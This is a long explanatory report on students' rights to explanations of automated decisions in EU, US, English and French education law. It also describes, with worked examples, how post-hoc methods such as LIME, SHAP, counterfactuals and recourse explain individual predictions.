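The invented loan applicant with 165 points would have different protections in the US and the EU. An American lender has to write to the applicant within 30 days, and the applicant can sue for losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages if the lender breaks the rules. But nobody has to reconsider a refusal that followed the rules. In the EU, the applicant may have to ask for the detailed explanation, but can then discuss it with someone at the bank, who has to hear their side. This helps an applicant who had a good reason for missing payments more than one who has too much debt.

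## What must schools, universities and exam boards explain?

Legislators wrote most of the rules on explanation with lenders, employers and public agencies in mind, so students usually have only the protection that the general rules give them. Two recent laws do name education. The EU's AI Act lists several educational uses as high-risk, and a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 covers decisions about enrolment and educational opportunities. England has instead required human judgment in marking its school exams, so somebody can at least give reasons for a mark.

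### Which educational uses the EU calls high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III to the Act lists the uses that qualify, and four of them are in education:

- deciding on admission to an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the results steer what they learn next
- assessing the level of education that a person should receive or can enter
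- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

Admissions models and programs that mark exams are clearly on the list. Platforms that choose exercises from a student's earlier answers seem to be on it too, although Kieser and colleagues class them as low-stakes. Early-warning systems are harder to place, because they predict results instead of evaluating them. The imaginary college's flags may fall outside the list if they only lead to an offer of tutoring, but they are probably on it if the college uses them to move students to an easier course. Turnitin's check on Newby's essay would also be a doubtful case in Europe, since he was not sitting a test.

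The Act makes an exception for listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, for instance because they check work that a person has already finished. The preamble gives the example of a program that compares a teacher's marks with that teacher's usual pattern and flags anomalies. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a model that predicts how individual students will perform almost certainly profiles them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on classifying systems and has until August 2027 to issue the final ones.

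### Does the AI Act's right to an explanation apply yet?

Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system on the Annex III list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then owes them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

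The Article 86 right is wider than the GDPR's in one respect, because it also covers decisions that are not fully automated, such as when an admissions officer reads a score and then rejects the applicant. But it requires less explanation of the software. A university could accurately report that it ranked applicants by score and that a tutor read the top 400, without explaining how the system calculated the scores. It is debatable whether the "main elements of the decision" include the features behind a score, though if the tutor looked only at the score, it is hard to see what other elements there could be. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a fully automated rejection would normally come under the GDPR, as the CJEU interpreted it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

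The Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Article 86 is in a later chapter that kept its original date, so formally it has applied since August 2026.

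However, the postponed sections include Article 6, the rule that makes a system on the Annex III list high-risk. A university could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027 and therefore nothing to explain. A rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list directly, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too but did not.

The amended Article 111(2) helps the university more. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to its suppliers and users only if the design changes significantly afterwards. This covers admissions systems already in use today. The main exceptions are the Act's outright prohibitions and systems intended for public authorities, whose suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. The preamble extends the exemption to later copies of the same model, so a private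 university could buy one in 2029 and still owe nobody an explanation under the Act. It is less clear whether refitting a model each year on new records would count as a significant design change.

Article 86 will probably give students little they can enforce before December 2027. For a system already in use at a public university, they may have to wait until August 2030.

The postponed part of the Act also includes the duty to tell people, including students, that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, whether or not they ask. It also includes the suppliers' duty to build systems whose output the buyer can interpret.

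### Colorado tells the reviewer more than the student

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never implemented it. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is narrower (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The bill applies when software affects the outcome of a decision about someone's access to education, for instance by scoring or ranking applicants, and is more than a trivial factor in that decision.

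The Colorado law excludes low-stakes and routine processes, including "classroom personalization". It also excludes student support that doesn't materially influence a decision about access to education. A platform that chooses exercises is therefore normally outside the law, though the EU's list appears to include it. The imaginary college's early-warning system is normally outside the law too, unless the college uses the flags to help decide who may stay on a course.

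An institution must tell people before it uses a covered system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the institution has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also explain how to ask for more information, including the software's name, version and developer and the categories and sources of personal data it used. The person can then ask the institution to correct wrong data and to have someone reconsider the decision, though it only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

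The law defines the review fairly strictly. The reviewer must have the authority and training to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not simply default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the output. The law doesn't entitle the student to be told these factors.

This makes some sense, since the reviewer is the one who can change the result. But the reviewer may not know that a student had a good reason for missing classes, and the student can't tell whether the reason is worth mentioning. A list of data categories might include attendance, but it would not show whether attendance affected the result. The student also can't use the right of correction to change the score itself, because the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores.

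Institutions may withhold trade secrets if they tell the person that they have withheld something. The law creates no new right to sue, and only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a first-time offender 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 to implement the law in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little staff time, the department can't look into many individual complaints.

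The attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures and reviews by 1 January 2027, and may use them to set standards for describing the software's role. A draft dated 6 October went to a public hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the final version would appear only shortly before businesses had to comply. The attorney general's office has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that a policy statement doesn't bind the office. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules.

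Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement has been suspended after the AI company xAI sued in April. But xAI challenged the 2024 law, which the new one replaces, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to be ready for 1 January. Schools would therefore be unwise to count on a delay.

### Older rights to student records

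The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a 1974 US federal law, applies to schools and universities that take money from the Department of Education. Parents can see their child's education records within 45 days of asking, and this right passes to the student at 18 or on entering college. The regulations also require schools to answer reasonable requests to explain and interpret the records.

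A risk score in a pupil's file would probably count as an education record. A Wisconsin parent who had heard of the early-warning system could therefore have asked the school to show them the child's score and explain it. The school might have answered that the score was the share of very similar students who had graduated on time. It would not have had to hand over the model, because the model is not a record about the child. Families can also ask a school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading, but they can't use this procedure to dispute a grade or another judgment.

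Colorado lets schools meet their new duties through these FERPA procedures and their existing complaints processes, which spares them from running two systems. But some schools may offer little more than their old form for correcting records, which doesn't help someone whose records are right and who wants the decision reconsidered. The law requires a reasonable way to ask for reconsideration "where applicable", so much depends on how the attorney general's rules define that phrase.

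California's rules on automated decisions also become binding on 1 January 2027. They cover admission, the award of qualifications, suspension and expulsion, but only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. People can ask why the business used the software, how the software processed their information to produce its output, and how the business used that output. This is more than Colorado offers students. But Zweifel-Keegan stresses that the rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act. That act excludes public bodies and most non-profit organisations, so the rules may apply to a large for-profit college but not to the University of California.

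Under these rules, people can often opt out of an automated decision. A college doesn't have to offer an opt-out from an admissions system if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the course, and if the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

### England requires a human judgment in exam marking

Ofqual regulates about 240 organisations that award school and vocational qualifications in England. In September 2023 it told them that they must not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Its rules require human judgment in marking decisions, and Ofqual (2024) added that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how AI awards marks could make the results unfair. Ofqual still allows computer marking that applies a fixed scheme set by human experts, such as an answer key, because it does not count this as AI.

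In January 2026 Ofqual published a working paper on how AI might fit into marking. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, compares four kinds of system, and they differ a good deal in how far anyone could explain a mark:

| | Can an expert trace how it reached the mark? | Does the same answer always get the same mark? |
|---|---|---|
| **Model using features that its designers chose, fitted to human marks** | Yes | Yes |
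| **Deep neural network fitted to human marks** | No | Yes |
| **Large language model further trained on human marks** | No | Not necessarily |
| **General large language model given instructions** | No | Not necessarily |

A general large language model appeals to exam boards because it could mark many subjects without further training for each. But a mark from either kind of language model is hard to defend to a candidate. If the same essay can get 14 on Monday and 16 on Tuesday, even a perfect explanation of the 14 doesn't tell the candidate why it was not a 16. Human markers vary too, but an exam board can train them together, and they can point to the part of the mark scheme they applied.

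Williamson finds no general case yet for using AI to mark high-stakes exams, and wants separate evidence for each qualification. Agreement with human marks is not enough, because a program could match them for the wrong reasons, such as rewarding length. Williamson also warns that methods for explaining deep networks can mislead. Ofqual does support research on using AI to check human marking, for example by picking out scripts that deserve a second look.

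The rule doesn't clearly cover the wide range of arrangements between AI as the sole marker and AI as a checker. For example, a program might propose every mark while a person approves 60 of them an hour. Williamson says that using AI as the "sole or primary marker" would break the current rules, which suggests that this arrangement would too. But Williamson also says that Ofqual still has to settle the type and degree of human involvement.

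Ofqual updated its policy on regulating AI in July 2026. The new version includes more on efficiency, innovation and growth, according to Ofqual's summary. Ofqual's regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reprinted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

None of this gives candidates a right to an explanation of their marks. They can ask, usually through their school, for a copy of the marked paper and a review of the marking. The reviewer corrects errors but does not replace one reasonable mark with another. Ofqual's rule does not cover homework and class tests. The Department for Education's 2025 guidance allows teachers to use AI to help with such low-stakes marking if they check the results.

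### Academic judgement

British universities award their own degrees, so Ofqual's rule does not cover them, and each sets its own policy on AI marking. Some forbid staff from putting students' work into outside AI tools. Others let markers draft feedback with AI as long as a person decides the mark.

The law gives universities a reason to keep that person. Students in England and Wales who have completed their university's complaints procedure can complain for free to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. But the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering any part of a complaint that concerns "academic judgment", and courts are also reluctant to second-guess such judgments. The adjudicator treats academic judgment as a judgment that requires an academic expert's opinion. This normally includes the mark for an essay, but not whether the university added up the marks correctly,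 followed its own procedures or showed bias.

A student who thinks an essay deserved 65 rather than 58 therefore can't get an outsider to re-mark it, and the university hardly has to defend the number. This protection depends on an academic having judged the essay. If a language model produced the 58 and nobody read the essay, the university would struggle to describe the mark as an expert's judgment. The student could instead complain about the procedure, which the adjudicator can consider. The university would then have to justify a mark it might be unable to explain.

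The university could reply that academics wrote the marking criteria, tested the software and chose to rely on it, so every mark reflects their judgment. This would reasonably defend the decision to use the software, but it would not show that anybody had judged this student's essay. The university's position would be much stronger if a marker had read the essay before seeing the software's proposed mark and had noted the reasons for their own, though the university would then have saved much less time.

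Data protection law could also apply. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR, and since February 2026 organisations have been freer to automate significant decisions, except when they use sensitive data such as health records. But when a decision is made without "meaningful human involvement", they must give the person information about it and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards would probably cover a final degree mark that came straight from a program, so a marker who merely clicked "approve" could leave the university open to both kinds of complaint.

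### France protects the panel's deliberations

French students apply for most first-year places through a national platform, Parcoursup. Each course ranks its own applicants, and the platform passes on offers in that order. The state has published the code for the national part, but the ranking matters more to applicants, and many courses prepare it with software that combines school marks and other information. Staff generally choose the weights, so these tools are closer to written rules than to learned systems.

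When a French public body uses an algorithm to make a decision about a person, it must normally disclose on request which data it used and how it weighted them in that person's case. Institutions that admit students through Parcoursup, the national admissions platform, have to disclose less. Applicants can request only the criteria, how the admissions panel examined applications, and the educational reasons for the decision in their own case, because the Education Code protects the secrecy of the panels' deliberations.

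The student union UNEF tried to obtain the algorithm that the University of the Antilles had used. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, refused in 2019, ruling that only applicants could claim information, and only about their own cases. The Constitutional Council upheld this restriction in April 2020, on the condition that every institution publish, after each admissions round, the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms. Future applicants can therefore learn something from these reports, but rejected applicants still can't recalculate their place in the ranking.

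The Constitutional Council had set a stricter limit on learned systems in 2018. A public body may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. The body must understand the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. A French public university that let a neural network reject applicants by itself would find this requirement hard to meet.

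### One rejected applicant under five sets of rules

Suppose a university uses a learned system to score applications for a nursing degree out of 100, and staff read only those that score 70 or more. One applicant has an A in chemistry, but the system has recorded a C. She scores 61, and the university rejects her. With the right grade she would have scored 72, and staff would have read her application.

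In Colorado, from January, she would receive a letter within 30 days explaining that software had scored her application too low for anyone to read it. If she asked, she would learn the product's name and that it used her school grades. She could then ask to correct the chemistry grade and have a person reconsider the rejection. But FERPA does not count people who have never attended an institution as its students, so a university that relied only on its FERPA procedures might have none that she could use. The Colorado law does cover people whose access to education an institution evaluates, and she could complain to the attorney general.

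California's new rules would not entitle her to anything from a public university. If she asked a for-profit college covered by the rules, it would have to explain how the software had used her information to produce its output, which should reveal the wrong grade. Most other American states would give her no general right to an explanation.

In Ireland, where the GDPR applies, the rejection would be fully automated, so the university would first have to show that one of the exceptions allowed it to automate the decision. She could ask for her data, the procedure and principles the university had actually applied to them, and a person to reconsider the result. The university might tell her that an A in chemistry would have raised her score to 72. If an officer had looked at the application with the score beside it, her claim under the GDPR would be weaker, and Article 86 of the AI Act would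 probably not help her yet.

In France, a public university would have trouble justifying the procedure. If a panel had used a weighted formula to help it decide, the applicant could ask for the criteria and the educational reasons for her rejection, but she would not receive the formula or the weights. If the university answered that her science grades were too weak, she would probably be suspicious, since she had an A.

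In England, the university would have to tell her about the automated decision and let her contest it before a person. She could also request her data and information about the logic behind the decision. British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but do not have to follow it. She could not take the rejection to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles complaints only from students and former students.

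She could find the wrong grade by checking her data, without knowing anything about the model. But if the grade was right and she lost points because past students from her school had often dropped out, her data would look correct, and she would need the reasons behind the score. She would be most likely to get them in Ireland or from a for-profit college in California. In Colorado, the reasons would go to the reviewer, if she thought a review was worth requesting.

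## How can one decision of a complex model be explained afterwards?

If the rejected nursing applicant's data are correct, she needs the reasons for her score, and her university can't find those by inspecting a complex model. But its staff can run the model on her application, change one entry, see how that affects the score, and repeat this as often as they like. Most post-hoc explanations come from experiments like this. Researchers call a method model-agnostic if it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, because it then works on any model.

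*XAI-Arena* (2026) lists five methods as common in practice. Two of them, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, describe only the model as a whole. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. At the imaginary college, the average score would be 12% if every student had good attendance and 38% if every student had poor attendance. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles one feature's values among the students. Neither method can explain to a student why the model flagged her. Attendance makes a 48-point difference for students with poor quiz marks, like her, and a 4-point difference for those with good marks, but the plot shows only the 26-point average. The other three methods, LIME, SHAP and DiCE, can explain her individual case.

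### LIME: a simple formula that holds near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave fairly simply among cases close to the one in question. LIME works as follows:

1. The program describes the case in parts that a person would recognise. For an essay these might be its words, even if the model itself works with unnamed numbers.
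2. It makes many altered copies of the case by removing parts at random.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the real case.
5. It fits a formula that adds up points for a handful of parts and matches the model best on the copies with the most weight. Those points are the explanation.

The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real case and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Take the college's student with poor attendance and poor quiz marks, and choose σ so that each changed feature halves the weight. Two yes/no features allow only four versions of the student, so the program can use them all:

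| Version of the student | Model's score | Weight | Simple formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As she is** | 68% | 1 | 63.1% |
| **Attendance made good** | 20% | 1/2 | 29.8% |
| **Quiz marks made good** | 8% | 1/2 | 17.8% |
| **Both made good** | 4% | 1/4 | −15.6% |

The best-fitting formula starts at −15.6 and adds 33.3 points for poor attendance and 45.3 for poor quiz marks. It gives an impossible negative score to a student with neither problem, but that version of the student has the least weight in the fit. The explanation would be that quiz marks counted most and attendance somewhat less.

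The numbers depend heavily on σ. If all four versions had the same weight, attendance would get 26 points and quiz marks 38. If each change cut the weight to a tenth, they would get 44 and 56. Neither the student's record nor the model determines which σ is right. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a formula of this kind may not be faithful if the model bends sharply even close to the case, as the college's model does. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user.

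LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program was right 94% of the time on messages outside its training data. LIME showed that for one message it had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A similar check on a marking program could show that it rewards a phrase from the exam board's answer template. The exact points LIME gives each word hardly matter here, because knowing which words the program relied on is enough to reveal the fault.

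### SHAP: dividing a score among the features

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. Several researchers later used his rule to explain predictions, treating the features as the members of the group. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this work together under the name SHAP. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a starting value plus a number for each feature.

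SHAP starts from the average prediction and asks how it changes as someone learns the student's features one at a time. At the college, the averages are:

| What someone knows about the student | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 25% |
| **Only that attendance is poor** | 38% |
| **Only that quiz marks are poor** | 44% |
| **Both** | 68% |

The 38% is the average of 8% and 68%, the two rates for students with poor attendance, and the 44% is the average of 20% and 68%. If attendance is considered first, it raises the estimate by 13 points, and the quiz marks then add 30. In the opposite order, the quiz marks add 19 and attendance adds 24. SHAP averages over the orders, so attendance gets (13 + 24) / 2 = 18.5 points and quiz marks get (19 + 30) / 2 = 24.5. These add up to the 43-point difference between the average student and this one.

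For any number of features n, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only those features are known. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

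The same result follows from looking at each feature alone. Attendance adds 13 points and quiz marks add 19, which leaves 11 of the 43 points. Those 11 arise only because the student has both problems, and SHAP gives half of them to each. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only division that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the case must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination. These conditions are sensible, but the even split is still a convention. LIME's formula broke the first condition when it scored the student at 63.1% instead of 68%.

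The shares also depend on what the student is compared with. If the comparison is a student with neither problem, whose score is 4%, attendance gets 26 points and quiz marks get 38. American lenders must also choose a comparison when they pick reason codes. If a model only adds up points, a feature's SHAP value is the person's points for that feature minus the average. For the invented loan applicant, SHAP would therefore give the gaps from the average of all applicants, including 34 points for length of credit history. SHAP extends that calculation to models whose features interact.

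When features are related, it is also unclear what "knowing only attendance" means. Suppose half of the college's students have poor quiz marks, but 80% of students with poor attendance do. The average score of real students with poor attendance is then 56%. A program that fills in the unknown quiz marks from the whole college gets 38% instead. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the first figure and offer the second as a simplification, so two SHAP programs can give the same student different shares.

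With 40 features, the formula needs predictions for over a trillion sets. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, tries only a sample of them. It then fits a weighted formula much as LIME does, but with weights that make the result approach the Shapley shares. For forests and similar models, TreeExplainer computes exact values quickly by using the structure of the trees. *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance* (2025) uses it on a large set of Brazilian school data.

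### Counterfactuals: the nearest case with a different result

A student who knows that attendance contributed 18.5 points to her score still can't tell whether better attendance would have prevented the flag. Subtracting those points gives 49.5%, barely under the college's 50% line, but the model's score for a student with good attendance and poor quiz marks is 20%. If the line were 40%, subtraction would suggest that neither better attendance nor better quiz marks would have been enough alone, when either would have been.

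A counterfactual explanation, the kind that the CJEU suggested in CK's case, answers her question directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement of which different feature values, with everything else unchanged, would have produced another score. The best counterfactual, for them, usually changes as little as possible. To find it, a program searches for an altered case x′ that minimises

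λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case x′, y′ is the output the person wants, and d measures the distance between the two cases. The program raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The model stays fixed while the case changes, which is like fitting a model in reverse.

The student needs a score of 50% or less. Good attendance alone would give her 20%, good quiz marks alone 8%, and both together 4%. The first two options each need only one change, so they are equally close to her actual record, and the college should tell her about both. No division of the 43 points could have shown her that fixing either problem would have been enough.

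When features are numeric, the nearest counterfactual depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much people typically vary on that feature, then adding the results. Suppose the college recorded exact percentages, and students typically differ from the middle student by 5 points in attendance and 10 in quiz marks. If a student could avoid the flag with 15 more points in attendance or 20 more in quizzes, the distances would be 3 and 2, so the program would recommend improving the quiz marks. This measure counts a change as small if many people differ by that much. It doesn't measure the effort each change takes, which could be very different for a student with a long bus journey.

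Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. With a crude distance measure, the search produced hypothetical students who were partly white and partly black. When the program allowed only valid values for race, it produced a grade average of 8.4 on a scale that normally ends at 4. A better distance measure gave usable answers. For example, one student would have got an average predicted grade with an entrance score of 34.0, and another with a score of 33.5 if they had also been white.

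That second answer is useless as advice, but it shows that the prediction for this student depended on race. A counterfactual that doesn't include race, however, doesn't show that the model ignores it. The counterfactuals for white students never included race, although the same model was using it.

Wachter and colleagues also assume that each feature can change without affecting the others. They justify this partly on the grounds that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data, and a wrong entry for one feature doesn't alter the rest. The assumption suits the nursing applicant whose chemistry grade was recorded wrongly, but it is less suitable for advice, since a student who attends more classes will probably do better on the quizzes too.

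Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so a person who sees only one may miss the option they would prefer. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published a method in 2020, DiCE (diverse counterfactual explanations), that produces several that differ from one another. An institution can let the student choose among them or show only the one that suits the institution.

### Recourse: changes that the person can still make

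A counterfactual becomes recourse when the person can carry it out. The program therefore needs limits on which features may change, in which direction, by how much and by when. At the college, the student's attendance for the first half of the course is already on record, but she can still raise it for the second half. If she learns only that good attendance would have prevented the flag, she won't know how far she can still raise her overall figure.

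In *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R*, Le, Abel and Laforge (2026) build such limits into a system for students at the Open University. A fairly simple model predicts whether a student will pass the next assessment, using the student's record up to 14 or 7 days beforehand. A second program then searches for the lowest-effort plan that raises the prediction above a chosen threshold. The possible actions include reviewing quizzes, revisiting course pages and attending a support session, each with an effort score. A separate check rejects any plan that runs past the deadline, exceeds the effort budget or would change a fixed fact about the student.

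The system produced 127,972 plans, averaging just over one action each. All of them reached the line and passed the check. But when Le and colleagues added a rule that the materials had to be available at the right time, 12.5% of the plans in a test of 200 cases failed. A recourse system can enforce only the limits someone has written down, and students have others, such as jobs and children.

On average, the plans raised the predicted chance of passing by 38 percentage points, but it is hard to believe that roughly one action would help a student that much. The model measures study largely by clicks, and students who click on more quizzes may already be more diligent. A student could also follow a plan by clicking through quizzes without reading them. Le and colleagues say their study doesn't establish that following a plan would improve results.

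The plans were also fragile. Their stability score was 0.656 when the student's data changed slightly but only 0.228 when the model was retrained. If a university retrains its model every year, a student could complete last year's plan and still be flagged. The university could avoid this without a better algorithm by making it policy to honour the old plan.

### KTCF: counterfactuals for a model of what a student knows

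Knowledge tracing is a harder case because its input is a long series of right and wrong answers instead of a few facts about the student. In *KTCF*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) developed a counterfactual method for it. Suppose the model predicts that a student will get a question on leap years wrong. The method searches for earlier wrong answers that, had they been right, would have changed the prediction.

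The search minimizes the sum of three penalties: one for a low predicted chance of success on the target topic, one for each answer changed, and one for changing answers on topics far from the target on a map of related topics. After every step, the program restores all the answers that were originally right, so an explanation can never imply that the student should have got something wrong. A second program turns the resulting topics into a study plan. It starts from the target, repeatedly adds the nearest topic not yet on the list, and then reverses the order.

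Kim and colleagues used mathematics answers from 18,066 students and a map of 1,175 topics. Their knowledge-tracing model predicted about 83% of answers correctly. They then drew 200 test cases from students who had got more than 45% of their answers wrong, and compared KTCF with DiCE and with the original method of Wachter and colleagues:

| | KTCF | Wachter and colleagues' method | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
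| **Explanations that reversed the prediction** | 93% | 72.5% | 88% |
| **Answers changed, on average** | 50 | 67 | 76 |
| **Of these, right answers changed to wrong** | 0 | 41 | 35 |

The zero was guaranteed because the program restores right answers. That rule matters because about half or more of the changes from the older methods would have been absurd as advice. In the leap-year example, KTCF's list had five topics, including remainders, calendar cycles and leap years. DiCE's list had 20 entries, some repeated, and included magic squares and statistics tables.

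KTCF's lead in reversing predictions is less secure. The search starts from a provisional set of answers, and the 93% comes from the best of five ways of choosing that set. When KTCF started from random answers, as the older methods did, it reversed only 72% of predictions, well below DiCE's rate. Kim and colleagues also tried other starting points for the older methods and found that those methods' results varied a lot with the settings.

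Fifty changed answers is also about a quarter of each student's record, so the advice is manageable only after the program has grouped the answers by topic. The student can't change those old answers. Practising calendar cycles now would add new right answers to the end of her record, but KTCF tests a record in which the old answers were right. A simple extra check would be to add the new answers and see whether the prediction changes. A trial with students would be needed to show whether she would learn more, and Kim and colleagues leave that to future work.

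### Explaining by similar past cases

An institution can also explain a prediction by showing similar past cases. The college could tell the flagged student that of 25 earlier students with her attendance and quiz marks, 17 failed and 8 passed. Wisconsin's early-warning score summarized past cases similarly. A variant called the nearest unlike neighbour shows the most similar person who got the opposite result. This example serves as a counterfactual, with the advantage that its combination of features has actually occurred.

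Related methods use a prototype, a typical member of a group. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tsiakmaki and Ragos, who used prototypes to guide counterfactuals about which students would pass a final exam. Kim and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because they regard each student's learning as individual. But their model also learned from other students' answers, so the objection would apply to its predictions as much as to explanations by example.

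Past cases are easy to understand, and a teacher may notice a relevant difference between students that is not recorded in the model's features. But a complex model may group students in ways that no teacher would. Citing past cases can also compromise privacy, because in a small course "a student with your marks who failed last year" may be somebody the reader knows.

### Which methods researchers in education use

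Yu and colleagues divide work on explanation in education into interpretable models, post-hoc methods and help from large language models. Post-hoc methods are widely used because researchers tend to build the model first. In *Model Interpretability in the Educational Data Mining Context*, Carvalho, Mattos and Aguiar (2026) reviewed 65 studies published from 2017 to 2024, 47 of which predicted students' or schools' performance. They found that researchers often added interpretability afterwards instead of designing for it.

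SHAP is the usual choice. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Choi, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers studying computer science and other STEM courses used it more than any other method, but mostly to rank features across a whole model and seldom to explain one student's result. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) also found that SHAP was the most common method, used in 17 studies against seven for the next. Its popularity is weak evidence that it gives the best explanations, since it is also free software that works with most models.

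A ranking of features across the whole model may help a college redesign a course, but it doesn't explain why a particular student was flagged. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Student Performance Prediction and Generating Personalized Actionable Feedback*, turned SHAP values for Open University students into individual reports and matched the most influential features with prioritised advice. This matching goes beyond what SHAP calculates, because a large SHAP value for a feature doesn't show that changing the feature would alter the prediction, much less the student's result. The model also used demographic facts that nobody can change.

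Combining explanation methods can help. Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (*Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, 2026) used both SHAP and DiCE to explain a model that predicted student performance in a data-structures course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The data covered 244 students, with 42 assessment scores each. After 24 assessments, the model flagged 20 of the 67 students in the test semester. Of those 20, 19 went on to get less than a C, as did five students it had not flagged. Both methods put homework 1 to 4 and homework 6 among the most influential early work.

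But the SHAP and DiCE rankings of the assessments by importance grew less alike as the semester went on. By the end, the two methods almost never put an assessment in the same position, and the correlation between their rankings was only about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical order. Some of this difference is expected, because SHAP divides the current prediction among the model's inputs, while DiCE looks for small changes to the inputs that would reverse the prediction. Lu and colleagues advise instructors to work on any assessments that both methods pick out for a student. If there are none, the instructor chooses between SHAP's explanation of the current prediction and the changes DiCE suggests.

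This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but most of the assessments that matter in this model are over by the middle of the course. A student who learns in week 10 that a better mark on homework 2 would have changed the prediction can't act on that counterfactual unless the instructor accepts late work. The instructor can still use it as a clue that the student never mastered that week's topic.

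Altukhi and Pradhan (2026), in *Integrating Explainable AI in Education*, found no standard way of producing explanations in education. The 35 articles they reviewed described 95 challenges and only five advances. *Transparent Adaptive Learning via Data-Centric Multimodal Explainable AI* (2025) criticises SHAP and LIME for often assuming technical knowledge and for giving every user the same fixed output. Students and teachers usually need an explanation written as a sentence, though a bar chart of SHAP values may suit a developer.

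### From numbers to a sentence

Wachter and colleagues' program wrote its own sentences by putting the changed values into a template. An institution could do this for any of these methods, or have a language model write the text, at the risk that it adds reasons of its own. These are possible messages about the college's flagged student, assuming that the college scores everyone again before the exam:

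| Method | To the student | To the teacher | What the messages leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LIME** | Your quiz marks did most to raise your score, followed by your attendance. | For students close to this one, poor quiz marks add about 45 points and poor attendance about 33. | The two problems matter mainly in combination, and another σ would give other numbers. |
| **SHAP** | Your score is well above average, a little more because of your quiz marks than your attendance. | The score is 43 points above average: 24.5 from quiz marks and 18.5 from attendance. | Fixing either problem would have prevented the flag. |
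| **Counterfactual** | We would not have flagged you if either your attendance or your quiz marks had been good. | Good attendance alone would have given 20%, and good quiz marks alone 8%. The line is 50%. | Better attendance or marks may not cause the student to pass. |
| **Recourse** | You can still come off the list by doing well on the remaining quizzes. | There are enough quizzes left to bring the average up, but too few classes to repair the attendance record. | The college may change the model or the line before then. |
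| **Similar cases** | Of 25 past students with a record like yours, 17 failed and 8 passed. | These are the anonymised records of the 8 who passed. | Nobody has established what made the difference for those 8. |

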